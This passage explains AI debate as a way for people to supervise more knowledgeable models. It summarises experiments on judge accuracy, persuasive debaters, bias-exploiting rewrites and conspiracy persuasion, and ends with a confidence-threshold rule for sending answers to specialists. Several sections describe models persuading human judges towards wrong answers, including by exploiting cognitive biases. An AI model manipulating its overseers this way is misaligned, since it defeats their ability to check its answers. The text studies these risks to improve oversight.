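In a debate, each side can also answer the other. AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created that gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judges. The debates proceeded as follows:

1. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and each received one of two answers to a question about it.
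2. They argued for three rounds, in up to 150 words each time, and could quote the story. A program marked the quotations that matched the text.
3. A person who had not seen the story read the debate and chose an answer.

The judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy. These judges had weeks of practice, and the researchers had selected them partly for the quality of their explanations, so casual users would probably do worse.

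The marked quotations were essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the model defending the wrong answer could have made up a different story. In many fields no single text settles the question, so checking quotations would help less.

Newer experiments found smaller gains. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single adviser was randomly assigned to the right or wrong side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judging each claim took about 11 minutes.

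Chatbots are usually right more often than a randomly assigned adviser. Rahman and colleagues' session counts imply that people were right 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people kept responding this way, they would do better with a single adviser than with a debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether the model can be trusted. When a model is known to be reliable, a debate hides the most useful information, which is the answer the model would choose.

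In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each subject. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

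The gain from debate looks less impressive given that guessing would score 50%. People who started at 41.3% and then tossed a coin would also have improved, by about nine points. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 with the single adviser. With groups that small, the debate group's 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could also be due to chance. Combining several people's judgements after the debate, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but an ordinary user doesn't have other people's judgements to combine.

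### Whether the more persuasive side wins

Debate helps only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that a model convinced of a wrong answer might defend it just as well as its opponent defends the right one.

Khan and colleagues found some evidence that persuasiveness can help in debates. They had models write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. The opposite happened with single advisers. However, the judges in this part of the study were language models, and the debaters again had marked quotations.

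*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasive style can also lead people to the wrong answer. Each of the 369 participants read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common weaknesses in human judgement. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

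Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one language model, so the average effect of such rewriting may be smaller than the one they report. They also do not show that models learn these tactics without being told to use them. But their debaters followed instructions to stick to the facts of the story, so a debate can mislead people even when neither side invents evidence.

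People were right 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order, but they used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to solve.

A single persuasive model may be riskier than a debate, because nobody argues the other side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for it or against it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which is some support for letting people hear the other side.

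### Sending doubtful answers to a person

A developer can also show the model's answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold and send the other questions to a specialist. The reader then doesn't have to interpret a score, but she sometimes has to wait for the specialist's answer, and the developer has to pay for the specialist's time. The selective automation described earlier applied a similar rule to visual puzzles.

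The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that the specialist is right with probability r, a review costs k and a mistake costs H. The answer should stand if its probability of being right is above

r − k/H

If a specialist is right 95% of the time, a review costs $50 and a mistake costs $1,000, the threshold is 90%. If a mistake costs $10,000, the threshold rises to 94.5%. The formula works only if the confidence scores are calibrated.

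In an invented example, a hospital tests a 90% confidence threshold on questions about common conditions, then uses it for rare diseases, where the model is overconfident. The specialist is right 95% of the time in both fields.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Common conditions | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass the threshold | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong answers among them | 24 | 180 |
| Questions sent to the specialist | 200 | 400 |
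| Specialist's mistakes | 10 | 20 |
| Right answers overall | 966 | 800 |

For common conditions, the system gets more than the 950 answers right that the specialist would get alone, and it saves 800 reviews. For rare diseases, it gets 150 fewer right than the specialist would, and 180 patients receive a wrong answer that no specialist has seen. The hospital might not notice, because the specialist reviews only the questions where the model's confidence was low.

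Raising the threshold for rare diseases would help only if right answers about them tend to score higher than wrong ones. On the specialist medical questions described earlier, some models' scores barely separated the two, which no threshold can fix. A threshold set in a field where the model is underconfident would be too low for other fields, and one set for rare diseases could send specialists many common questions that the model answers well.

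In the debate experiments, the same confidence threshold gave different results in different settings, although it applied to the judges' confidence and not the model's. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 94% were right. When Carro and colleagues did the same for judgements about science and technology, 74% were right. A developer who relied on the first result would have expected 6% of the judgements in the second study to be wrong, but 26% were. The judges and tasks differed in many ways, so the subject alone may not explain the gap.

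To avoid this, the hospital would have to test the threshold on graded answers from each field. It should also send the specialist a random sample of the answers that pass, because otherwise it couldn't tell if the threshold had stopped working.
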